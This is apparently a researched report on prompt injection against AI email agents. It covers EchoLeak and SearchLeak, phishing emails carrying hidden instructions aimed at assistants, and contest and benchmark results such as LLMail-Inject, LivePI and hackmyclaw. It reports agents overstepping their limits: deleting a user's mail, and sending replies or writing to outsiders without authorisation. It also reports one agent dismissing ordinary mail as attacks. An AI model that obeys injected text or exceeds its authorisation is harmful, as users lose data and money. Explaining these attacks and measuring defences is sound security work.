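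That phrase doesn't quite fit this case, because no company blamed the algorithm and Yue publicly took the blame herself. Crawford's worry about who is responsible still applies, though. Hundreds of contributors had written OpenClaw, and a separate company may well have supplied the model. A week earlier, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) had reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was joining OpenAI. If the agent had deleted a client's contract, it is hard to say whom Yue could have held to account.

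Crawford wants audits that trace an agent's actions from beginning to end and identify who was responsible for each part. For OpenClaw, tracing the actions is fairly easy because the transcript is already on the user's computer. But most users wouldn't know how to read it, and it can't show who should have made the agent wait.

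## Hostile mail: EchoLeak in 2025 and phishing aimed at assistants in 2026

A stranger can also turn a mail agent against its user, though no outsider was involved in the deletions from Summer Yue's inbox. In the best-documented case, a single email was enough, even if the user never opened it. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

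### How an unopened email reached Copilot

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, her stored files, her Teams chats and the company's internal websites, and puts the passages that look most relevant into the model's context window along with her question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, points out that they can reach it by emailing an employee.

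The search also covers messages she has never opened, so if a stranger's email looks relevant to her question about parental leave, the model processes it before she has seen it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aim's researchers considered EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning the target doesn't have to click on or open anything. She did have to ask Copilot a question, and the search had to pick the hostile email. But Aim's test email came up for questions on various topics, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to know what she would ask.

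The attack could have leaked anything in the model's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, the passages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and her company. It would not have leaked the whole mailbox at once, but Copilot searches for material that fits the question, so a manager who asked about planned redundancies would have exposed the documents about them. The attacker could also keep the hostile email out of the sources Copilot listed with its answer, so she would have seen no sign that it was involved. As far as Aim knew, users and their administrators could have done nothing to prevent the attack.

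*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how several of Microsoft's safeguards failed together. One should have recognised the hostile email, and others should have kept the data from leaving. A patient attacker can keep changing an attack until it works, so three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks can't be relied on to let only one in a thousand through, as they would if they failed independently. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder and technology chief, told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues had spent about three months on reverse engineering. A criminal group would need to do that work only once and could then use the result against any number of companies.

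### LLM scope violation

Ravia calls the underlying problem "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). It occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Suppose the purchasing manager asks her agent to deal with the timber supplier's email, and the context also contains a competitor's quote. The supplier's email should affect what the agent tells her about the oak, but not what it does with the quote. If his text can make the agent send him the quote, he has used her access to get a document he couldn't have opened himself.

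The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, prohibits this by giving a program only the access its task requires. Ravia compares the hostile email to a program with few permissions that gets a more privileged program to fetch data for it. In an ordinary computer system, the operating system can identify which program is making a request and refuse it. Copilot put the outsider's email and the company's files in the same context, and the model could not reliably keep their permissions separate.

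Ravia argues that "scope violation" is a useful term even though "prompt injection" already covers EchoLeak. He compares it to "stack overflow", the name programmers gave to one type of buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data. Naming that type helped them build a specific guard that makes most stack overflows impossible to exploit, and he hopes the new term will help in the same way. A filter that looks for hostile wording has to handle endless topics, tones and languages, and good collections of real attacks to train it on are scarce. A guard against scope violations could instead check which data an outsider's text is affecting.

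That idea is promising, but the definition doesn't make clear what "explicit consent" covers. People often want an agent to look up internal data in response to an outsider's email. Here, the supplier's question leads the agent to check the production schedule to work out whether ash would do instead of oak, but the purchasing manager never listed the documents his question might involve. A usable rule has to let the agent look up the schedule for her while stopping it from sending the schedule to him. Two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, enforce limits of this kind outside the model.

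### Nearly five months to repair

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* adds that Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found more flaws in May. Microsoft had first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through the affected apps. Gruss thought the fix had taken a very long time. Customers did not have to install anything, because Microsoft made the change in its own service.

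The official entry, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". This score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with how much damage could follow, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a lower rating of 7.5, which counts the exposure of data as severe but assumes that the attacker can't alter or destroy anything. It also assumes that the attack needs no action from the user.

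Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had allowed it to address the issue "before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw outside research. Aim knew of no affected customers either. It is probably true that no customers were affected, given how much work the attack took and that no victim has come forward. But outsiders can't easily check, because victims would have seen nothing unusual and any records that could reveal an attack would mostly be on Microsoft's servers.

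### SearchLeak needed one click

A year later, the security company Varonis disclosed another flaw in Copilot, in the search function of the enterprise version. According to Varonis's own account, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), an attacker could have stolen emails, meeting details, private company files and the one-time codes that people use to confirm a login. The codes might have been the worst loss, because a thief who already has an employee's password may need only the code to get into her account.

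Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required the user to click a link. After the click, the attack needed no password or further action, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so an employee who checked where it led, as people are usually advised to do, would have found nothing wrong.

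Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the time Varonis described it in June 2026. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5 because the user had to click, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains. The National Vulnerability Database, which the American government runs, judged that the attack needed no user action and scored it 7.5. Requiring a click protects a large company much less than it protects any one employee, who may well ignore the link. If 3% of people click, an attacker who writes to 100 employees can expect three victims.

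Researchers have continued to find such flaws. Darktrace, another security company, describes ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw disclosed in September 2025 that let attackers steal personal data through an agent connected to the user's email. OpenAI has fixed it. In August 2026, Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written summary.

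### Most injected text was meant for filters

Researchers found all of these flaws by looking for them. The evidence that criminals send emails aimed at people's mail agents is newer and much weaker. In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the company's analysts had found emails containing hidden prompts for AI assistants. But its example was a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, which is evidence that such attacks were possible but not that attackers were sending them.

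For much of the following year, attackers seem to have been more interested in the AI that screens incoming email. Security companies increasingly use language models to judge whether an email is dangerous, and a sender can try to persuade the model that a dangerous email is safe. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that such attempts made up almost all of the prompt injection that their employer, Sublime Security, had been seeing in real mail by June 2026. Sublime's Luke Wescott told IT Brew that the senders were "seeing what they can get away with". If such an attempt succeeds, the filter delivers a phishing email that it should have stopped.

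An email can contain hidden text without being aimed at an AI. Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that hid text using a technique borrowed from prompt-injection research. Signs of the technique rose sharply on 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. The senders were using it against ordinary filters, and the hidden text contained no instructions for a language model. Counting every email with hidden text as an attack on AI assistants would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. To know whom a message was written for, somebody has to check whether the hidden text contains instructions for a model.

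### Two reports from October 2026

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. Its attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained instructions meant to make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent, so that a recipient who had overlooked it would go back and open it.

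In another Barracuda example, involving an invoice, the sender wanted the assistant's summary to include a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did so might then have sent money to the attacker. Neither the sum nor the company is public.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of fake invoices, each for about $88,000, that Sublime observed on 22 October. The senders impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and also posed as chief executives or cofounders of the targeted organisations. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. To hurry them, the senders offered a 10% discount, worth about $8,800, that would soon expire. They also forged earlier correspondence to make the invoice look expected.

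All of this was ordinary invoice fraud. The new part was an instruction telling any agent that processed the controller's mail to forward the email and its invoice to an accounts-payable address within the same company. Staff there would normally question an $88,000 request from a stranger, but they might have taken this one as approved because it came from the controller's own mailbox.

The attacker wasn't after the controller's data, so the attack didn't need the full lethal trifecta. The forwarding address was inside the company, so a rule that let the agent send mail only to colleagues wouldn't have stopped it. An approval request might have helped, but "Forward this invoice to accounts payable?" is the sort of request a busy controller approves without much thought. She would have a better chance of catching the attack if the request also showed that the instruction to forward came from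 an incoming email, not from her.

### How far the evidence goes

The October reports are good evidence that criminals have begun sending such emails. Sublime's example is particularly convincing, because an order to forward an invoice to accounts payable makes little sense if it is aimed at a spam filter. The sender evidently expected some controllers to have agents that could forward mail.

It's much less clear how common these emails are. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it reported was, according to Mascellino, and Trent gives no number of messages for the one Sublime reported. For comparison, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million fraudulent emails whose senders posed as chief executives and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. Those emails also showed signs of AI writing and included forged correspondence, but Microsoft presented them as an attempt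 to deceive accounts staff, not their software. Ordinary fraud on that scale is almost certainly a far bigger danger to companies at present than emails aimed at AI assistants.

Neither Mascellino nor Trent reports a case in which an agent obeyed a concealed instruction or a company lost money. When Sublime tried its messages on several models, some never mentioned the instruction, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report the email. None of them obeyed it, but they may have had no way to forward anything. If so, we can infer little from the test about how an agent that can forward email would behave.

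The presence of an instruction in an email also isn't evidence that it works. Criminals who have never seen an agent obey one might still try it, because adding a few lines takes almost no effort and can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. If senders added such an instruction to a million emails and one in every 100,000 led to an extra payment of $50,000, they would make an extra $500,000 even though 99.999% of the attempts failed.

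The companies behind these reports also sell email security products. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) reports that Barracuda launched an AI-based product in June 2026, when its chief executive said that email had become a much bigger target because people and AI now meet there. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises protection against the kind of email the company had found. The page's list of recent posts includes one titled "Stop email prompt injection to safely enable AI agents in the inbox", dated 21 October, the day before the company observed the invoice campaign.

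This is a reason to be careful about how urgent these companies make the threat sound, but only a weak reason to doubt that the emails exist, since the companies scan huge amounts of mail and would risk their reputation by inventing samples. Both have also published things that don't help their sales. Sublime's researchers said in June that nearly all the prompt injection they saw was aimed at security tools, and the company admits on its sales page that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection yet. Barracuda said that no single control would stop every variation.

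### Why a false summary is dangerous

Removing the agent's ability to send mail would have made the instruction in Sublime's campaign useless, but it would not have stopped the false task in Barracuda's invoice example. There, the attacker only needed the agent to write a misleading summary, because the employee would have made the change herself.

*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes how this could happen to a careful person. She notices a suspicious email, ignores it, and later asks her assistant to summarise the inbox. The assistant then recommends doing what the email asked. The software developer Apollo Raines told Arntz that people have learned to be suspicious of email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". Arntz writes for Malwarebytes, another seller of security software, but his argument doesn't depend on how common the attacks are.

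A summary also removes the clues that people use to recognise fraud. In the inbox, the purchasing manager could notice that the timber supplier's address had changed, that he never writes so formally, or that his email about new bank details arrived at three in the morning. In her digest, "Update the timber supplier's bank details before Friday" would appear between a real meeting and a real invoice, written in the same style.

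In July 2025, the researcher Marco Figueroa showed that an attacker could produce such a summary. His email made Google's Gemini add a false warning that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password, along with a fake support number to call. Google said that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in real attacks, according to TechBriefly (2025). An anti-phishing filter might have caught the same warning in an ordinary email, but in Gemini's summary it looked like an alert from Google.

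A small experiment at the security company Forcepoint in August 2026 measured the effect more carefully. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney compared two versions of an invoice email that a human reader could barely tell apart, one of which contained instructions for the summariser. He defined a successful attack in writing before starting, then ran each version ten times.

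All ten summaries of the clean email named the right contact and gave the real deadline of 21 August. The ten summaries of the other version all omitted both, gave a false date of 3 September, and put the invoice amount at €46,200, more than five times the real sum. None mentioned that the email contained conflicting information. The omissions could do as much damage as the false amount, because somebody who relied on the summary would have missed the deadline without knowing there was one.

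Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to vary its output as little as possible. Ten runs of the same email are therefore closer to one observation repeated ten times than to ten separate tests. He also used only one hostile email and deliberately left out every recommended protection. The experiment shows that a carelessly built summariser can be completely unreliable, but not how often a commercial product would fail. Larger experiments have since measured attack success rates against defended systems.

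### Summaries of forged mail

Gibney recommends giving the summariser only the text that the user can see, which should stop many attacks of the kind he tested. But in September 2026, Forcepoint followed up with six more test emails. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that forged content in an email thread could change the summary even when the email had no hidden text and nothing that resembled a command.

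That result makes the line between prompt injection and plain lying hard to draw. If an email includes a forged conversation in which the chief executive approves an invoice, an obedient and accurate summariser may write that the chief executive approved it. The summariser has followed no hostile instruction and left nothing out, but the summary is false because it treats the sender's claim as fact. Stopping every prompt injection wouldn't prevent this mistake. Forged correspondence is common, since both Sublime's campaign and the million emails Microsoft described included it.

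Mail agents may still make people safer from fraud overall if they filter out enough of it. Suppose the purchasing manager falls for 1% of fraudulent requests when she reads the emails herself, and for 10% when her agent presents them as tasks. If the agent leaves out 95% of the fraudulent emails, she falls for 0.5% of the total, half as many as before. If it leaves out 80%, she falls for 2%, twice as many. With these invented figures, the agent has to remove more than 90% of the fraud to make her safer, because she trusts the requests it presents more.

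Approval requests help less here than one would expect. If the user approves a payment because her digest says the supplier has new bank details, the same agent has written both the request and the digest she relied on. In many cases there won't be an approval request, because the user reads the task and changes the details in the accounting program herself. The company's records will then show an authorised employee making a normal change.

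Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details, and Trent adds that someone should confirm such changes by calling back. The call must go to a number the company already had, because a number in the email could belong to the attacker. Calling would expose the fraud whether the false text was hidden, forged or a lie, and whether or not an agent had summarised it. Companies rarely change a supplier's bank details, so a ten-minute call each time is little work compared with a possible loss of $88,000.

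The agent can make that call more likely by describing the request accurately. It should write that an email asks for a change to the timber supplier's bank details, rather than list "Update the timber supplier's bank details" as a task. It should also show the sender's full address and mention if she has never received mail from that address before. The harness can take the address and the history directly from the mailbox, so this part of the warning doesn't have to depend on the model the attacker is trying to influence.

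## Testing mail agents against attack: LLMail-Inject and later experiments

Gibney tried one hostile email on one unprotected summariser. To learn whether protection works, people must attack protected systems many times, and in December 2024 Microsoft invited the public to do so. Its contest, LLMail-Inject, offered prizes for emails that made a simulated mail assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. Microsoft wrote in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) that one purpose was to let people try prompt injection in a safe but realistic setting.

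### How the contest worked

In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a participant wrote the subject and body of an email, and the organisers' software added it to a mailbox of invented messages. A simulated user then made a fixed request, which the assistant answered using a language model that could also send email. An attempt succeeded only if the email reached the model, no defence flagged it, and the model sent the exact message the organisers had specified to the correct address.

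In the first of four levels, the user asked for a summary of her two latest emails, one of which was the attacker's. In the second, she asked for a summary of ten. In the third, she asked about a particular project, so the attacker's email also had to be among the ten that a search returned, much as in EchoLeak. The fourth, the only level that tested data theft, worked like the third, but the outgoing message had to contain a profit forecast from somebody else's email.

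Participants knew which defence they faced and could read published descriptions of how it worked. After each attempt, they learned which steps of the attack had succeeded, and they were not penalised for failures. They never saw the assistant's answer, its standing instructions or the exact name of the tool it used to send email.

The organisers compared four defences and a combination of all of them:

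- A text classifier, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, judges from an email's text whether it contains an injection.
- Spotlighting marks all outside text in a distinctive way and instructs the model not to follow orders inside the marks.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, and raises an alarm if the model seems to have moved to a different task.
- An LLM judge is a language model with the single job of deciding whether an email contains an attack.

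The first round ran until February 2025 and drew 621 people in 292 teams, who submitted 370,724 emails. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second round in March and April, in which 218 more people submitted 90,916 emails. In total, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, about 208,000 of them distinct.

The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024. Its failure rates are out of date, but the contest is still the most detailed public record of how people attack a defended mail agent.

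### How well the defences held

In the first round, about 24,400 emails made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted. The defences flagged 21,400 of these, or 88%, which left some 3,000 complete successes, less than 1% of all submissions.

This figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because a team could try hundreds of times and needed to succeed only once. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the teams that attacked a defence eventually beat it. The middle column below gives this share for the data-theft level with GPT-4o-mini. The last column covers all four levels and both models.

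| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not reported |

The number of attempts varied hugely around the averages in the last column. For the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 948 attempts, so a few very persistent teams pulled the average up. The column also leaves out every team that gave up, so it understates how hard each defence was to beat. Even so, the difference between 89 and 506 attempts matters to somebody typing each email by hand, but much less to somebody using a program to write and send them.

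The text classifier probably did worst because it had only the email's text to go on, and ordinary work email is full of requests. A language-model judge can consider whether a request is addressed to the user or to her assistant, but it requires an extra model run for every incoming message.

A defence that flags everything would stop all attacks, so false alarms matter too. The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages. For a consultant who gets 90 genuine messages a day, 5% would mean four or five false alarms daily. In a later analysis with stricter settings, the detectors flagged none of the roughly 300 harmless synthetic emails. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, or nearly one of the consultant's genuine messages a day, and real mail may trigger more false alarms because it is messier than synthetic mail.

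Nobody in the second round got past the full combination of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. But the organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the TaskTracker models and several other things at once, so the result can't show which change helped.

### What fixed tests miss

Before the contest, researchers usually measured resistance to prompt injection with a fixed collection of 100 to 1,000 attacks built from a few templates. Models can do very well on such a collection without being safe. SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on the older tests. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest, 32% succeeded against it. The success rate against GPT-5 was at most 0.2% on tests of agents but 22.8% with the contest attacks, and 47% of the contest attacks succeeded against GPT-5 mini.

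These replay rates could overstate or understate the risk to newer models. In the contest, only about 7% of the emails that reached the model made it send the message the attacker wanted, even counting those the defences caught. A replay rate of 30% or 50% on newer models therefore suggests that the researchers replayed mainly attacks that had already worked on something. But nobody had adapted those attacks to the newer models, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

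An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the model was doing when the hostile email arrived. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave SecAlign 4,300 attacks from the same contest, and it sent no emails. In that test the agent was told to summarise the mail and flag anything suspicious, which may well account for much of the difference between 32% and zero.

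In that test, however, SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of the attacks, while the ordinary Llama model it was built from flagged 89.8%. Training the model to disregard hostile text seems to have made it worse at alerting the user to it. The user would be safe from those particular emails but wouldn't know that somebody was trying to attack her.

Fixed tests also can't show how a defence performs against attackers who adjust after each failure. Over a few months, the contestants learned a good deal about the text classifier, whose first version caught 60% of the effective attacks from the first round but only 43% of those from the second. The LLM judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, which means its misses rose from 6 to 35 per 1,000 attacks. TaskTracker did better on the second round's attacks than on the first's. The attacks had become harder for some defences to catch and easier for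 others, which is a good argument for using several.

Emails that escaped detection made the assistant use its sending tool only 4% of the time, compared with 19% for emails that a defence caught. The changes attackers made to get an email past a detector evidently tended to make it less effective on the model.

Attacks may now take less effort, because people no longer have to devise them themselves. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 study the successful attacks and write 500 new ones. Without any trial and error, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

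### LivePI and the working mailbox

LLMail-Inject used an invented mailbox and an assistant with one tool. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a setup closer to Summer Yue's. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to a Gmail account, three chat services, the web and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all of which they controlled. They then planted 169 attacks in the places such an agent reads.

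The attacks had five aims: sending a stranger a summary of the user's recent private mail, searching the user's files for wallet details and emailing them out, turning off the computer's firewall, running the attacker's program, and transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. If an attack would have left traces in the outbox, security settings or transaction records, the researchers checked those too.

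| Model | Email (50 attacks) | Local documents (50) | Group chat (15) | All 169 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 100% | 29.6% |

The last column also includes 50 attacks in public web posts, which worked only on Gemini, and four in shared software, which worked at least half the time on every model.

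OpenClaw resisted attacks by email fairly well but did not resist attacks through group chat at all. Zhao and colleagues found the likely reason in OpenClaw's code, which gave group messages the same label as the user's own words but labelled email as the output of a tool. A stranger in the group could therefore give orders with the user's apparent authority, even if OpenClaw would have refused a private message from him. For Claude, 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chat. A better model might not have helped much against these attacks, because the mistake was in the harness.

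The email figures are rough. Claude's 2% is one success in 50, which is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 11%. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex is probably real, but the one between Claude and Kimi could easily be chance. The 50 email attacks also came from only ten templates, each adapted to the five aims. The researchers tried each attack once per model.

Zhao and colleagues also did not adjust the attacks after they failed. Judging by LLMail-Inject, these rates describe an attacker who sends a generic attack and moves on, and one who kept trying would succeed more often. With extra filters and rules outside the model, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, but Zhao and colleagues had tailored those rules to the attacks in their own test.

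### A claim the agent can't check

Most of these tests treat prompt injection as a problem of distinguishing instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this approach will cover less and less of the danger. A competent agent often should act on an email's contents. If a colleague asks for a refund and writes that the department head has approved it, the agent should perhaps process the refund if the approval is real, but the email would be worded the same way if it were not.

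Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. A patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. They ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. An attacker who can't make the model ignore its rules can still give it a false answer to one of these questions, so that the action seems to follow the rules.

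Their proof compares two cases in which the agent has exactly the same information. In both, the purchasing manager's timber supplier writes that she accepted the ash by phone this morning and asks for written confirmation, but she accepted it in only one of them. Let p be the probability that the agent sends the confirmation. If the call was real, the agent fails her with probability 1 − p, by holding up an order she wanted. If the supplier made it up, the agent fails her with probability p. Better training can change p, but the two failure probabilities always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

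This proves less than the paper's title may suggest, because it applies only when the agent can't tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that such situations must arise in every deployment. The agent can also distinguish the cases by getting more evidence. For example, it could ask the purchasing manager whether she accepted the ash, which she can answer from memory in a few seconds. A human secretary with the same email couldn't tell the cases apart either, and would ask the manager.

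The argument therefore shows that the model alone can't rule out every attack while still acting on every honest message, but not that attacks are impossible to eliminate. An agent without a send tool can't send the false confirmation, however plausible the email is, although it can't send genuine ones either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right that checking has limits. A phone log would show that the supplier called, but not what was agreed. Each kind of check covers only some claims, and a user who has to confirm every claim herself gains little from using the agent.

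### How often false context works

The experiments in the same paper are more alarming than the proof, though some need careful reading. In one, the user asked only for a summary, and each email contained either a false claim that the assistant had authority to reply or a neutral remark that an automated reply would be fine. An ordinary Llama model wrongly replied to 54% of the emails with the false claim and 50% of the neutral ones. The false claim added only four percentage points, so the bigger problem was how often the model replied when asked only to summarize.

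Without any adaptation, such emails led a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send a reply in only one of 150 scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of Sonnet act as the attacker and rewrite each email after every failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate rose to 96.7%, whereas a test using only the original emails would have put it at under 1%. The best of the rewritten emails also worked on other models without further changes, at rates from 63% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

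However, the agent's standing instructions told it to send replies directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. This ruled out escalation, the obvious remedy for a claim the agent can't verify. The attacking copy could also read those instructions, which a real attacker usually can't, and any unauthorised email counted as a success, however harmless. The 96.7% figure is good evidence that a model's judgement can't be the only safeguard, but it doesn't estimate how often a product that asks for approval would do damage.

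Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, the user had allowed the agent to handle one kind of request from a particular person, who later asked for something else. Without earlier requests to learn from, three leading models carried out the unauthorised request in 30% to 36% of cases. After seeing a few examples of legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7% of cases, but the other two still did so in about 24%.

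In the second, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with one that required writing to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude in 6%. When the user had said in one sentence that external messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. However, Yue's experience shows that such an instruction may not stay in the context window.

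### Six thousand emails and no leak

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a single hobbyist project. In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave Fiu, an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, an email address and a file of secrets, and challenged strangers to extract the secrets by email. According to the contest page, hackmyclaw (2026), the prize eventually reached $1,000, and the only protection was 10 to 20 lines of instructions. Fiu technically could send email but had been told not to without its owner's approval.

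In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that the agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. Google suspended the account because of the traffic. By June, according to Willison (2026), 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts and running the model had cost $500, but nobody had obtained the secret.

This is an impressive result, and it suggests that mail agents can resist many attacks. In LivePI, the same model on the same software obeyed one hostile email in 50. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 120 leaks. One likely reason for the difference is that Fiu's instructions prohibited it from revealing the file or running commands in response to an email.

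But Fiu had an unusually easy job. Nearly all of its mail was hostile, so it could treat everything as an attack without losing anything. After a few hundred messages it began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that this looked like a coordinated security exercise. The contest didn't measure how often Fiu blocked legitimate mail. A purchasing manager's agent can't dismiss its mail as attacks, because most of the requests it receives are genuine.

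The attackers also got almost no feedback. Fiu normally didn't reply, so a failed attempt taught them nothing, whereas participants in LLMail-Inject learned after each attempt how far they had got. Irarrázaval thinks that someone who could exchange twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent twenty at once. Serious attackers can get feedback by buying the same product and practising on their own mailbox. Aim Labs spent about three months studying Copilot before it found EchoLeak, and few people would do that for $1,000.

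Willison concluded that the labs' training seems to have made these attacks much harder. He would still not use an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attacks can't rule out that a more sophisticated one would succeed.

### What the developers report

Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the security company Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

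In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (March 2026), Dziemian reported on a larger Gray Swan contest, in which 464 participants had to take control of an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

Later models do much better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Claude Opus 5 then improved on it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives its attack success rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with a web browser. These tests differ from the one for Opus 4.5, so although models have clearly improved, the fall from 63% to 2% doesn't show by how much.

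Anthropic's next release came in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. A review of that card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes that resistance to injection had improved again, but that Mythos 5.1 had a relative weakness: it accepted claims of authorisation that can't be verified. That finding comes from tests of general behaviour, not email handling, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expected this weakness to remain as models learned to resist cruder attacks.

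OpenAI's and Google's models are harder to compare. When VentureBeat compared the three companies' disclosures, at the time of GPT-5.2, only Anthropic had published how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. Google reported only improvements over its earlier models. Willison mentions that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on prompt injection, and the company admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. A buyer choosing between mail agents would need results from the same test, with the same number of attempts, for all three companies.

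### Small rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three rates. The first is Opus 4.5's 4.7%. The second is 0.13%, the rate per attempt that would produce Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts. The third is 0.05%, roughly the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no leak in hackmyclaw's 6,000 attempts.

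| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 38% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

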